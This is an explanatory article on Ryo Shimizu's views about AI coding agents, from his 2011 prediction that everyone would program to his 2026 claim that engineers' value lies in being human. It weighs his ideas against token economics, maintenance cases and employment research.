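# Ryo Shimizu (shi3z) on AI, programmers and the future of work

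## Who is Ryo Shimizu, and where do these views come from?

Ryo Shimizu (清水亮), known online as shi3z, is a Japanese programmer and writer. Shimizu started the software company UEI in 2003 and also founded Ghelia (ギリア), which sells artificial intelligence to businesses. In 2011, about a decade before anyone could ask a machine for a working program in plain Japanese, Shimizu argued publicly that programming would stop being a specialist's trade. Shimizu returned to the subject in 2026 in a two-part interview with AIdiver, a Japanese outlet that covers AI. By then, large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text or code on request, were writing much of the world's software.

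### Career

Shimizu, born in 1976, studied at the University of Electro-Communications. While a student, Shimizu worked on the operating system for Microsoft's next games console, according to *Shimizu Ryō*, a profile from about 2017 on nippon.com. Shimizu joined the internet company Dwango in 1998 and became vice president of Dwango North America, then left to found UEI (Ubiquitous Entertainment Inc.), according to the same profile. Nippon.com also lists a book, *Yoku wakaru jinkōchinō* (Understanding AI). According to an undated note on TechWave, a Japanese technology news site, about a podcast with Shimizu as guest, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, recognised Shimizu as a "genius programmer / super creator". The first remark the host noted from the conversation was about making humankind happy.

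People can use UEI's best-known products with very little training. In 2011 the company released enchant.js, a framework (ready-made code that programmers build on) for writing small games in JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Two years later it released the enchantMOON, a tablet that takes handwritten commands and whose operating system was developed partly from enchant.js. The Bridge, a news site about startups, reported in 2013 that UEI took more than 1,000 advance orders for the tablet, priced at 39,800 yen, and sold out in an hour. It also reported that the venture capital firm Jafco had invested 500 million yen in the company.

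Ghelia was founded in June 2017. In *Spin Out from Cybernetic Intelligence*, Sony CSL, a Sony research laboratory, describes it as a joint venture with UEI and WiL. Its technology came from a project that Sony CSL and UEI began in 2014, which included AI for processing handwriting, recognising images and searching technical documents. Ghelia offers this technology to leading companies in various industries. It also set out to build a platform where ordinary consumers could easily make their own AI systems and distribute them freely, which is close to what Shimizu had wanted for programming six years earlier.

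### The forecast of 2011

Shimizu explained that wish at length in a talk in the second half of 2011. The journalist Tsuruaki Yukawa (湯川) summarised the talk for TechWave in the first person, as though Shimizu were speaking, so some of the wording may be Yukawa's even though the argument is Shimizu's.

The talk began with the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011. Shimizu was on the way to a festival in Texas and helped raise about 20 million yen there in four days. After returning to Japan, Shimizu visited the Soma area of Fukushima, where the tsunami had swept away a relative's house. The money seemed hopelessly inadequate for damage on that scale. The Red Cross had collected 150 billion yen, but Shimizu had heard that each victim would get only about 300,000. Shimizu had spent ten years in business believing that creating wealth helped people, but now doubted this and turned to teaching.

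In May 2011 Shimizu opened the Akihabara Research Center, a project to teach selected students aged 16 to 22 everything he and his colleagues knew. enchant.js came out of the preparations, in which those students took part. Shimizu says a university student with no experience could take a one-day course and write a game the next day. That August, in Minamisoma, within 25 kilometres of the damaged nuclear plant, forty people made games for thirty hours without a break, using drawings by local children as artwork. Including other sites, more than a hundred developers took part, and about 30 per cent of the games used enchant.js.

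Based on this experience, Shimizu predicted that adults and children alike would soon be able to program. Games that once needed enormous programs had become easy to make, and technical progress kept making programs shorter. Shimizu called this outcome certain if the trend continued. With more hesitation, Shimizu suggested that the occupation of programmer might vanish once everyone could program, as typists and keypunchers (clerks who keyed in data for computers) had vanished once everyone could use a keyboard.

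Shimizu did not mean any of this as a warning. He argued that offices became far more productive after the typists went, and that people could spend their time on more creative work. He suggested that programming for money might likewise change as kenjutsu did, from a technique for killing with a sword into the sport of kendo, and that the pleasure of making things would remain.

Shimizu also backed a campaign that TechWave announced at about the same time, apparently late in 2011, with the slogan of turning all Japanese people into programmers. He said people should take up programming the way they go to a flower-arranging class. TechWave's motive was more industrial. It believed that planners and developers in Japanese IT worked apart, and that planners who had written a little code would think of better products. Yukawa, not Shimizu, made the pledge at the end of the announcement, in deadly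 earnest, to make every Japanese person a programmer.

Part of the argument had evidence behind it. In August 2011 TechWave gathered about twenty people in a beach house at Enoshima, including a primary-school boy and a woman who had never written JavaScript before, and in three hours they made games with enchant.js. A good framework evidently puts a small game within a beginner's reach, but it is a much bigger step to conclude that programming will end as an occupation. Programs in enchant.js were short because its developers had already written the difficult part, and somebody has to keep writing the difficult parts. The comparison with typists is also loose, because a programmer usually decides a good deal about what the program will do, while a typist copied out someone else's words. It suits implementation, which means turning a settled design into working code, better than it suits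 the whole job.

Shimizu expected everyone to program because programs would become short enough for anyone to write. Fifteen years later, people with no training do make software, but AI writes it for them, and the programs are as long as ever.

### How a coding agent works

The machine starts from an LLM, a kind of generative AI. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) explains in *生成AIの入門的な使い方と注意点*, a beginner's guide to using the technology, that the system has learned from a large quantity of documents on the internet. According to the guide, a person types an instruction and the system produces an answer that fits the context. In the guide's example, a person asks for travel ideas for a rainy day, and the system suggests hot springs, art museums and factory tours.

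An LLM processes text as tokens, each of which is a whole word, part of a word or sometimes a single Japanese character. The model calculates how probable each possible next token is, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Code is also text, so the same procedure produces programs. It also produces mistakes, and the ministry lists accuracy first among its four cautions for users. Users can at least check code by running it.

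A coding agent automates that remedy. It is an LLM connected to tools that let it write, run, test and correct code over many steps with little human input. Suppose somebody asks for a button that saves a table of customers as a file. The agent finds the code that draws the table and plans the work, perhaps writing an export function first and then attaching the button. It writes the code and runs the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether other programs give the right result. One test fails because a column is missing, so the agent gives the model the error message, the model corrects the code, and the agent runs the tests again. When they all pass, it stops and reports that the work is complete.

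The work may not be complete. Japanese names in such a file can turn into gibberish when a customer opens it in a spreadsheet program, and if no test covers that case, the agent gets no error to react to. A person has to notice the fault, describe it and restart the loop.

Each turn of the loop uses tokens, and providers usually charge by the token. The model keeps no memory between turns, so in a simple design the agent resends the whole history each time. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model processes 2,000 on the first turn, 4,000 on the second, and a total of 2,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 after *n* turns. Ten turns use 110,000 tokens and twenty use 420,000. Real bills rise less steeply, because agents shorten long histories and many providers discount text the model has already processed. Still, someone who halves the number of turns by asking for the right thing at the start can save much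 more than half the tokens. This is background to the headline of the first report on the 2026 interview, DeveloperZine's *教養とは、トークンを減らす技術である。清水亮氏が語るAI時代のエンジニアの資質*, which opens with the claim that *kyōyō* (教養), or broad general learning, is a technique for reducing tokens.

Professional teams tend to have a person review the code an agent writes. In GMOインターネットグループ's *ループエンジニアリングの実践* (2026), an engineer at the Japanese internet company GMO describes a team that handed implementation to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Code then came much faster, so there was more to review, but the number of reviewers and their hours stayed the same. The engineer holds that a team cannot merge code (add it to the shared version of the program) without understanding it, even if an AI wrote it. A few veterans held most of the knowledge of what to look for, and they kept writing the same comments. GMO had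 Claude Code turn those comments into automatic checks that post them on new code where they apply.

In vibe coding, a person describes what they want, looks at what the program does and asks for changes, without studying the code. The phrase dates from February 2025, according to DeveloperZine. The programmer Simon Willison, in *409 posts tagged “ai-assisted-programming”*, defines AI-assisted programming as the use of tools such as LLMs to help write code, and calls vibe coding "the less responsible subset of this". By that definition, the GMO team practises AI-assisted programming but not vibe coding, though both begin with the same agents. The difference matters for Shimizu's old forecast because the beginners on the beach at Enoshima were learning a programming language, however simple the game, while a vibe coder doesn't need to learn one.

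### The interview of 2026

AIdiver's interview with Shimizu is the main source for his recent views. DeveloperZine, the publisher Shoeisha's site for software engineers, published a report on each half of the interview in October 2026. The second is titled *AI時代に求められるエンジニアは「誰かのために何かを思いつける人」* ("The engineer the AI age needs is 'a person who can think of something for someone'").

Shimizu's views thus reach the reader through an interviewer and at least one other writer, so it helps to check who is making each statement. In the introduction to the first report, the editor states, without attributing the claim to Shimizu, that AI can now write a clone of a spreadsheet program in thirty minutes. In the introduction to the second, the editor quotes "being human" as Shimizu's answer to the question of what remains to engineers, then states, again without attribution, that engineers used to spend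 most of their role writing programs. Shimizu may agree with all of this, but only the words in quotation marks are presented as his, and even those went through an editor.

Comparisons over time need the same care. Yukawa's 2011 summary and DeveloperZine's 2026 reports are both second-hand and fifteen years apart. They can show that Shimizu's emphasis has moved from teaching everyone to write code towards the engineer's role when an agent writes it, but not when or why it moved.

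DeveloperZine introduces Shimizu as Ghelia's founder, who has watched the change both as an engineer and as a manager. As an engineer, Shimizu can speak from practice about what happens when a person gives an agent a job. But Ghelia, as Sony CSL describes it, sells AI to other companies, so it gains when its customers expect a lot from AI. This is a reason to be cautious about the forecasts but not to dismiss them, because Shimizu was already predicting the end of the programmer's occupation six years before Ghelia existed. UEI had something to promote in 2011 too, and the talk presents enchant.js as the tool that lets anyone write a game. Shimizu's claims about what an agent built and how long it took depend least on these interests, because another programmer can give an agent the same job and time it.

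## What has Shimizu found by building software with AI?

### The thirty-minute spreadsheet

DeveloperZine's editor introduces the first report on Shimizu's interview with the example of the spreadsheet program cloned in thirty minutes. The editor uses it to show that in just over a year and a half, vibe coding had advanced from prototypes to a complete application of a familiar kind.

The editor doesn't say that the clone was Shimizu's own experiment, although his name appears in the next sentence. The editor also doesn't name the model or tool, give the cost, or say how much of a spreadsheet program the clone contained.

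The clone's completeness matters most. "Clone" could fairly describe a grid that adds up columns, or a program that opens a company's twenty-year-old files, runs every formula in them and prints the same totals as before. Thirty minutes is easy to believe for the grid but would be astonishing for the full replacement. Anyone repeating the job would first have to decide which features count.

A smaller build from July 2026 is much easier to check, because Willison (2026), in *llm-coding-agent 0.1a0*, published his prompts and a transcript of the work. He made a simple coding agent with two prompts to Anthropic's model Fable 5. In the first, he asked for a written specification. In the second, he asked the AI to build the program by red/green test-driven development, in which a programmer writes a test that fails and then the code that makes it pass. He also asked for a series of commits (saved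 changes), each with passing tests and updated documentation.

### Kyōyō as a way to save tokens

DeveloperZine connects Shimizu with its headline's general claim about working with agents, that *kyōyō* is a technique for reducing tokens. The idea is presumably his, though an editor may have chosen the words. The claim is unusual because people more often associate *kyōyō* with history and literature than with computing costs. The reasoning is probably that someone who knows how a thing works can ask for it properly instead of using tokens on trial and error.

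For example, suppose cell A1 in a spreadsheet holds a price, B1 adds tax to it, and C1 adds a delivery charge to B1. When somebody changes the price, the program has to recalculate B1 before C1. Programmers handle this with a dependency graph, a map with an arrow from each cell to every cell that uses it. The program follows the arrows from the changed cell and recalculates only the cells it reaches, in the right order. If the arrows lead back to where they started, the formulas are circular, and the program should show an error instead of calculating forever.

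Someone who knows this can ask in the first message for a dependency graph and a check for circular formulas. If it then takes one round to build the program and another to correct details, at 20,000 tokens each, the job takes 40,000 tokens.

Suppose someone without that knowledge asks for a grid with formulas, and the agent writes a program that recalculates cells from the top left to the bottom right. If a formula refers to a cell further down, its total can be out of date. The user complains, and the agent makes the program go through the sheet twice. That fixes the total but slows everything down, and longer chains of formulas still come out wrong. Later a circular formula freezes the program. Ten rounds like this take 200,000 tokens, five times as many.

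With a simple agent that resends the whole history each round, the gap would be wider still, at 60,000 tokens against 1.1 million.

The programmer Boris Tane's way of working fits this reasoning. He has Claude write a plan before any code, adds notes to the plan, and has Claude revise it until it is right. Some notes reject an approach or supply knowledge of the business that Claude lacks. Others are as short as "not optional", written beside a setting that Claude had marked as optional. Even a note that short may prevent several rounds of repair later. The revisions also use tokens, so the habit saves tokens only when making the same corrections after the code was written would have used more.

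Willison's second prompt also packs a lot of knowledge into a few words. A beginner would be unlikely to know to ask for red/green test-driven development, or why it helps. But the agent has many files to write and tests to run between the prompts and the finished program, so even a two-prompt conversation can produce a large bill. There was also no beginner attempting the same job for comparison. A fair test of Shimizu's claim would give the same model and task to people with and without the relevant knowledge, and count the tokens each group used before its program passed the same checks.

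Such a test would need those checks because people who know little may use few tokens. Someone who has never heard of circular formulas may try the first version, like it and stop at 20,000 tokens, with a program that freezes the following week. Yoshinori Takesako (竹迫良範), a professor at the technical college Kamiyama Marugoto Kōsen, recommends not being satisfied with the AI's first output, and DeveloperZine's headline on an interview with him presents this as the key basic skill. People with that skill may well use more tokens than careless people. Takesako's advice is compatible with Shimizu's if Shimizu means the tokens it takes to get a good result, but conflicts with it if he means the size of the bill.

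### If the model already knows, or tokens are cheap

An obvious weakness of the spreadsheet example is that a strong model will probably use a dependency graph without being asked, because these graphs are textbook material and LLMs have learned from many textbooks and programs. If the model does, the beginner also finishes in two rounds, and the saving disappears.

This is a serious problem for the claim, because LLMs already have plenty of broad general learning. Tane's notes add narrower knowledge, such as a constraint specific to one business or the form of its data. A longtime accounts clerk may know these things better than a well-read engineer. As models improve, such local knowledge will probably save more tokens than *kyōyō* will.

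Broad knowledge still helps a person judge the result. Even a model that can explain circular formulas may fail to handle one, and a user who knows that they exist can type one in to check. The software engineer Ayaka Ikezawa (池澤あやか) holds a related view. In *凡庸なソフトウェアエンジニアは，AIオペレーターになるべきか*, Ikezawa (2026) recalls her shock when the coding tool Roo Code, used with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, created files, wrote code and ran commands from a single instruction. She came to feel less like an engineer than an "AI operator", and suggests that a good operator may need more ability than a traditional engineer. This is one engineer's impression, and newer models need less guidance than the one that shocked her, which dates from early 2025.

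Low token prices also weaken the claim. At an assumed price of ten dollars per million tokens, the 160,000 tokens saved in the example are worth $1.60, which is too little to justify acquiring a liberal education. The time saved matters more. If a person needs ten minutes in each round to wait for the agent, try the program and describe the fault, the eight extra rounds take eighty minutes. DeveloperZine's second report on Shimizu begins with the growing time that people spend waiting for AI to write code. The claim is therefore stronger if it is about rounds rather than tokens. Faster models would shorten the waiting, but a person would still have to try the program and notice what is wrong.

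Heavy users still worry about the bill. DeveloperZine's report on a study session for developers lists token consumption among the problems that workplaces meet when they introduce agents, along with output that doesn't fit their existing code. By contrast, WBUR's *Why the tech world is ‘tokenmaxxing’* (2026) describes a habit in the technology industry of using as much AI as possible, often at enormous expense. Shimizu's slogan is a useful corrective to that habit, but because tokens measure consumption rather than output, a small bill doesn't prove that an engineer is good either.

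### Software that somebody has to maintain

A demonstration ends once the program works on the screen, so a clone built in thirty minutes gives little idea of how well it could be maintained. Software that people depend on needs repairs and changes for years, often by programmers who didn't write it.

Willison (2026), in *268 posts tagged “coding-agents”*, quotes Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Stenberg discusses rewrites of curl by AI agents, which turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks. During those weeks, his project merged more than 300 commits, including a little over 200 bug fixes and repairs to a few security vulnerabilities. None of the rewrites had those 200 fixes. Stenberg expected another 200 or so in the following month and asked whether the rewrites would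 keep up.

Agents that can translate the whole of curl can presumably translate 200 fixes too, if somebody pays for the work each month and checks it. Stenberg is also understandably attached to the original. But his figures show that a clone copies a program as it stood on one day, and its owner then has to maintain it, which in this case means maintaining almost twice as many lines of code. A company that replaced its spreadsheet program with a clone built in thirty minutes would also have to maintain that clone.

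Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tries to measure part of this difference. In October 2026 it launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Maintainers may refuse working code because, for example, it duplicates something the project already has or would be harder to change later. So a model that produces an impressive application in half an hour can still do poorly when it has to add to someone else's code. The benchmark doesn't test whether a change still looks sensible after two years.

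The Japanese outsourcing company Transcosmos takes a stricter view. At the conference Developers Summit 2026 Summer, it gave a talk whose title says that vibe coding alone will make large-scale development fail. According to DeveloperZine, the company argues that working by feel reaches its limits in large business systems, which have strict requirements for quality, security and governance. Transcosmos proposes standardising development and having AI work within the standards, using Waterfall Boost, an environment it built. The name refers to waterfall, an older way of running projects in which a team finishes each stage, such as design, before starting the next.

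Transcosmos was promoting its own method, so it stood to gain if customers distrusted vibe coding. Its argument is still plausible. A bank can't accept a payment system just because it seemed to work when somebody tried it. But the argument is mainly against using vibe coding alone, which few people would propose for a bank's systems. The talk doesn't count against engineers who use agents and also test and review the code.

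Two programmers who built things they cared about took far longer than thirty minutes. In *Updating a side project with AI in 275 commits*, Hoyt (2026) describes spending a two-week break from his job on Gifty Weddings, a wedding gift registry that he wanted to turn into a wedding website builder. He used Claude Code with the model Opus 5 for most of the code. The site already had a server program from 2016 and a user interface from 2019, so the AI had to work with earlier design decisions. Hoyt also wanted to learn how to write high-quality code with AI, which takes longer than getting something to run.

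The other is Lalit Maganti, who made syntaqlite, a set of tools that check and format queries for the database SQLite. Willison (2026), in *41 posts tagged “agentic-engineering”*, reports that Maganti thought about the project for eight years and then built it with AI in three months. Shimizu could fairly claim Maganti as an example, since eight years of thinking must have improved the requests to the AI, but the building still took three months.

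### Loop engineering

Shimizu's claim about tokens assumes a person who asks for something, waits and asks again. Some programmers are trying to stop working this way. Tsuruaki Yukawa, the journalist who summarised Shimizu's talk in 2011, described the change for the business site ITmedia in *「もうプロンプトは書かない」 Claude Code生みの親が明かす“ループエンジニアリング”の衝撃* (2026). Yukawa reports that Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, no longer types prompts to Claude and regards writing loops as his job. In this practice, called loop engineering, a person designs a system that instructs agents and then lets it run.

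The software engineer Addy Osmani lists six parts of such a loop, which Yukawa compares to the parts of a factory. A schedule starts the work automatically, like the opening bell. Each agent has a separate workspace, so that several can work at once without damaging one another's files. Documents called skills hold the project's know-how, as a manual does. Connections let the agents reach databases and outside services. One agent makes the product and another inspects it. A memory outside the model keeps a record from one run to the next. A year earlier, developers had to write and maintain scripts for all this. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex now include nearly the same set of parts.

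Loops use many tokens. Yukawa cites an estimate that one agent running on its own uses about four times as many as ordinary chat, and a group of agents about fifteen times as many. The developer Peter Steinberger has acknowledged using $1.3 million worth of tokens in a month. In one accident, a loop called a broken tool 400 times in five minutes.

These multiples can outweigh the saving Shimizu describes. In the spreadsheet example, the beginner used 200,000 tokens over ten requests, and the expert's knowledge cut that to 40,000. If a group of agents then used fifteen times as many tokens for the same job, the expert's total would rise to 600,000, three times the beginner's. People who accept that increase evidently value their time more than the extra tokens.

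In a loop, an engineer writes knowledge into the skills once and the agents read it on every run. A good explanation of how the company calculates tax therefore keeps saving work, but a wrong one spoils every run until somebody notices. Osmani warns that a loop running unattended also makes mistakes unattended, and that people may stop thinking for themselves while code they never wrote piles up. In one of the most popular replies to a post by Steinberger, a user wrote that designing the loop is only half the job, and the other half is building in tests, type checks (automatic checks that code uses each kind of data correctly) and real errors that can reject bad work. An inspecting agent might well test the spreadsheet for a circular formula without being asked, but it could not test whether the totals follow the company's own rule for rounding tax unless someone who knew the rule had written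 it down.

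## What does Shimizu expect for programmers and office workers, and what is the advice?

### "Being human"

Engineers used to spend most of their working time writing programs, but now they spend more and more of it waiting for AI to write them. The editor of DeveloperZine's second report asks what is left for engineers. Shimizu's answer is "being human" (人間であること), rather than skill at implementation. In the editor's paraphrase, Shimizu thinks value is moving to psychology, *kyōyō* and ordinary kindness, such as picking up an empty can when nobody is watching.

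The step from idle engineers to empty cans also needs an economic premise. When one part of a job becomes easy, the parts that still take effort limit how much gets done, and people who are good at those parts become more valuable. If an agent can build a clinic's booking system in an afternoon, the clinic gains more from an engineer who notices that elderly patients still telephone because they can't find the button than from one who codes quickly.

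That is roughly what the headline means by calling the engineer the AI age needs "a person who can think of something for someone". The Japanese verb, *omoitsukeru*, means being able to hit on an idea, so the phrase covers more than doing what a customer asks. The clinic may never have asked for a bigger button, because it takes the phone calls for granted. An engineer who knows some psychology might guess why patients avoid the screen, and one who has read widely might remember how a library solved the same problem. Kindness motivates the engineer, especially to make improvements that no manager will notice, which is presumably why nobody is watching in the example of the can.

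Masato Sugiyama, another Japanese engineer, argued in a July 2026 talk, *ゼロをイチにする仕事が終わったあと*, that generative AI had sped up implementation so much that the bottlenecks were now deciding what to build, reviewing the result, and hierarchical organisations. He agrees with Shimizu about implementation but only partly about what replaces it, since kindness is not a substitute for reviewing code or reducing layers of management.

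An engineer at the Japanese software company Kaminashi provides a more concrete example. The engineer, who is also named Shimizu but is not Ryo Shimizu, is developing a new product for businesses. According to DeveloperZine's article *AIで実装は速くなったのに、なぜアウトカムは増えないのか？*, this engineer sees no point in just producing large numbers of features with AI. The engineer has used the time AI frees to visit customers' workplaces and learn how their business works, and has also pitched the service to visitors at trade fairs and won sales meetings. This supports Ryo Shimizu's emphasis on users, because someone who visits a workplace can notice things that nobody there would think to put in a prompt. The example is also more specific than advice to be human, because visiting, observing and selling are skills that many kind people lack.

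A machine may also be able to think of something for someone. Hiroaki Miyamoto (2026), in *AI が進展すると人は仕事を失うのか*, an overview in the *Japanese Journal of Labour Studies*, includes helping people come up with ideas in the intellectual work that generative AI already does. A current model asked what might annoy elderly patients about a booking page will probably mention small buttons. In that case, the engineer's advantage comes from having been in the clinic, or from caring enough to ask the question.

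Customers might also prefer a human. Miyamoto, an economist at Hitotsubashi University, borrows the term "nostalgic jobs" from the economist Anton Korinek for work that people want a human to do even if a machine could do it. His examples include judges, police officers, clergy and teachers. Programmers fit badly into this group, because most users never meet the person who made their software and wouldn't know if a machine had made it.

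### Tasks that disappear and jobs that disappear

In 2011 Shimizu suggested, with some hesitation and no date, that the whole occupation of programmer might vanish. In October 2026 Shimizu made the milder claim that engineers will remain but the value of their work is moving away from implementation. This claim has no deadline either, because Shimizu describes a change already under way. There is less information about business staff. DeveloperZine says the second half of the interview covers how their roles change, as well as engineers', but its introduction doesn't name any office job that will disappear or give a year when one might.

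"AI will write the code" and "there will be no programmers" are different forecasts, and either could come true without the other, because a job can disappear separately from the tasks that make it up. In Shimizu's 2011 comparison, typists lost their occupation while everybody else in the office took up typing. Coding agents could do the opposite, taking over the writing of code while people employed as engineers stay on.

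But automating a task can still eliminate jobs. Suppose writing code takes 60 of every 100 hours that a team spends on a product, and agents cut those 60 hours to 6. The product now takes 46 hours. If customers want only as much software as before, the company needs fewer than half of its engineers, even though they all did other work too. To keep everyone busy, demand has to grow to about 2.2 times its current level. If checking the agents' code adds 20 hours, the product takes 66, and demand has to grow by only about half. So the number of programmers depends heavily on how much more software people want once it is cheap. Shimizu's argument about value doesn't address that demand, though "being human" may explain which engineers a company keeps.

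In *パイロットがPRを承認する時代、『仕様駆動・ループ・サンドボックス』*, the blogger 小薗井 (Osonoi, 2026) expects plenty of demand for developers. He predicts that they will spend less time writing functions by hand and typing a prompt every time. His list of growing tasks is longer and includes writing specifications, deciding on architecture, designing loops and securing the environments in which agents run. He also expects developers to guarantee the safety and quality of AI systems, much as electricians maintain the grid. Osonoi thinks this may be a case of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total use, as happened with coal and steam engines. His method is weak because it counts kinds of task rather than hours. Writing functions by hand is a single entry in his table, although it used to fill most of an engineer's day.

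Satoshi Nakajima (中島聡), a programmer who worked on the basic design of Windows 95, is much gloomier. According to PIVOT (2026), a Japanese business video outlet, he thinks that within ten years AI could take over about 80 per cent of the white-collar work done at a computer. The Japanese word *shigoto* (仕事) can mean either work or a job, so he could mean 80 per cent of tasks or 80 per cent of jobs. In Japan, where employment customs make sudden mass dismissals unlikely, he expects the change to come gradually, through a steep fall in new hiring.

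### The employment evidence

Forecasts about whole occupations have tended to be too dramatic. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that about 47 per cent of US employment was at high risk of automation, and the same method gave about 49 per cent for Japan. Miyamoto points out that they rated occupations instead of tasks. They also used a statistical model to extend experts' judgements of 70 occupations to the rest of the 702, so any early misjudgement could spread. When other researchers looked at what individual workers did, they found 9 per cent of US jobs at high risk, compared with 38 per cent by the older method.

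This favours Shimizu's milder claim of 2026 over his bolder one of 2011, but task-based estimates can also be alarming. Researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania estimated how far LLMs could shorten the tasks in more than 1,000 occupations. They found that the model alone would affect at least half of the tasks in only 1.8 per cent of occupations, but that the figure rose to 46 per cent if they assumed software built around the model. Coding agents are software of this kind, which may help explain why programmers felt the change early.

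For office workers, Miyamoto describes an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang at MIT. They gave 453 university-educated professionals ordinary writing tasks, such as reports and business emails, and let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT. That group took about 40 per cent less time, and the quality of its work was about 18 per cent higher. Many used the AI's text almost unchanged, and those who edited it typically spent only a few minutes on it. This looks much like the engineer waiting for code. However, the experiment measured a task, so we can't conclude from it whether an employer would ask for more reports or hire fewer people to write them.

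In theory, new technology can destroy jobs when firms that use the old methods fail, and create them when firms that expect higher productivity invest and recruit. In Miyamoto's reading, the research offers little clear evidence that technical progress raises unemployment, at least in the long run.

His own work with Noritaka Kudoh is less reassuring. They found that the effect of automation may have a threshold, below which employment changes slowly and beyond which job losses and wage cuts can spread quickly. Recent US data contain signs that the threshold is falling. If they are right, several years of slow change would be poor evidence that the next few years will be similar.

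Miyamoto gives no count of Japanese jobs lost to AI, so the most direct employment figure comes from the United States. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier trend implies. They attribute the gap to people never being hired, rather than to layoffs, and name AI only as a possible cause. The size of the gap also depends on the trend chosen. If employers had previously hired unusually many office workers, some of the missing jobs might never have existed anyway. The figure covers white-collar work in general, so it can't show what is happening to programmers.

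Still, Nakajima expects this pattern in Japan, and Japanese software companies show signs of it. In its introduction to the interview with Yoshinori Takesako, DeveloperZine reports growing demand for leaders and managers who can contribute immediately, while some companies are holding back on hiring juniors and new graduates because training them is expensive. It gives no figures. If AI reduces employment this way, experienced engineers may see little of it, because the people affected are never hired at their companies.

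The damage would also last longer in Japan than in a country where people change jobs easily. In another study with Kudoh, Miyamoto found that AI does less harm, and more good, where workers can move between industries and occupations. Japan's labour market is comparatively rigid, and people who leave a job tend to struggle to find another. Shimizu's advice to become a more rounded person is reasonable but limited, because it won't make a company recruit a 45-year-old from another industry. Miyamoto therefore calls for institutions that make it easier to move.

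### What should a newcomer learn?

Shimizu bases his advice on what to learn on what he thinks will be valuable, which is psychology, *kyōyō* and ordinary kindness. DeveloperZine's introduction says the interview also covers how to train people from now on, but it doesn't set out a course. The 2011 courses were far more practical, and students soon produced a game. Reading and human sympathy take longer to develop, and it is harder to tell when someone has learned them.

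Tadashi Yoshimasa thinks a newcomer still has to learn to program. In *「生成AIコーディングのためには結局、プログラミング能力が前提」* (2026), he calls AI coding wonderful for hobby projects but says it lacks a great deal for professional use. He also thinks generative AI produces work that matches the user's ability, so someone without skill gets little from it. Yoshimasa heads an association for training Python engineers and the bodies that run certification exams in PHP and Rails, so he has an obvious interest in people continuing to study for exams, but his distinction between hobby and professional use is sensible.

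The claim that AI gives unskilled people little is harder to accept, because most of the research Miyamoto reviews suggests the opposite. Customer-support staff at one company handled about 15 per cent more enquiries an hour when they had an AI tool that suggested replies, and the least experienced and least skilled gained most. The experts gained little, and in some cases the quality of their answers fell slightly. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, too, the weaker writers improved most. In Japan, an AI system that predicted where taxi drivers would find passengers did little for veterans, who already knew where to look.

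None of these people were programming, though, and their mistakes were fairly easy to see. A support worker can read a suggested reply before sending it, while a beginner may be unable to read an agent's code at all. Quite possibly, AI helps beginners most in producing something and experts most in producing something a company can rely on. Yoshimasa's view would then be right for payment systems but too strict for many smaller projects.

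Takesako defends both the basics and the people who are still learning them. He has taught, worked on open-source software and security, and worked at the recruitment company Recruit, so he knows both schools and employers. His key basic skill is not being satisfied with the AI's first output, which requires knowing enough to see what is wrong with it. DeveloperZine introduces his interview by arguing that automating the writing of code hasn't made human engineers, or the training of young ones, worthless. This is partly a warning to employers, because a company that hires only leaders relies on others to have trained them, and if every company does the same, the supply eventually runs out.

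Another difficulty is that beginners used to learn by getting stuck. At an online event on 20 October 2026, Keita Yanagawa (柳川慶太) explained why he thinks engineers now find it harder to grow. According to DeveloperZine's article *「履歴書に書けるスキル」ほどAIに代替される？*, AI repairs broken code at once, so engineers lose the time they used to spend doubting themselves and puzzling over it. The title of the first article in a series on its sister site, CodeZine, makes the stronger claim that the age when engineers grew on their own is over and that AI broke the mechanism.

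There is probably some nostalgia in this. Much of the time people spent hunting for a missing bracket taught them little, but they did learn how programs fail. Someone who has never had to find a fault may not recognise one when an agent reports that all the tests have passed. Yanagawa's remedy is self-knowledge through the Enneagram, a system that sorts people into nine personality types. Its scientific support is thin, and it seems an odd substitute for debugging. It would be simpler to have trainees repair some broken programs without AI and then compare their repairs with an agent's.

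Osonoi has more practical advice for people already in work. He suggests writing the specification for the next piece of work before any code, turning one of the team's unwritten rules into a skill that agents can read, and defining "finished" as passing the tests. He also advises running agents inside a container or a cloud sandbox, closed-off environments that limit the harm a mistake can do. Somebody could start on all of this tomorrow, but it will go out of date sooner than a liberal education (*kyōyō*), which takes longer to acquire and is more useful over the length of a career. Ayaka Ikezawa writes in her column on the "AI operator" that her models and tools changed several times within a year and that nobody has settled on the best way to use them.

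### Can anyone hire for kindness?

People can teach psychology, and universities have taught broad learning for centuries, but it is more doubtful that kindness can be taught. Andrew Koh (2026), in *AI raises the premium on empathy-driven engineering*, shares much of Shimizu's view. He argues that as knowledge becomes easier to get, engineering students will need deep understanding and the ability to design with users in mind. He also asks whether people's deepest learning was taught to them or "caught" from a mentor. If kindness is caught, newcomers need to work beside considerate engineers for some time, which they can't do at a company that has stopped hiring juniors. Shimizu's advice therefore depends on the kind of training that Takesako wants employers to keep.

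Even if kindness can spread from person to person, employers would struggle to select for it. Hiring tests are changing, though. In *AI 時代に"活躍できる" エンジニアとは?* (2026), Shogo Sensui, chief technology officer of the testing company HireRoo, used data from 83,048 of its tests to discuss what employers have begun to measure. Such a test might assess how well a candidate questions an agent's work, or whether the candidate asks who will use the program. But Shimizu's example of kindness is someone who picks up a can when nobody is watching, and job candidates know they are being watched. If a company announced that it was recruiting for kindness, many applicants would prepare stories about their own. References from former colleagues would be better evidence, though new graduates have few of them.

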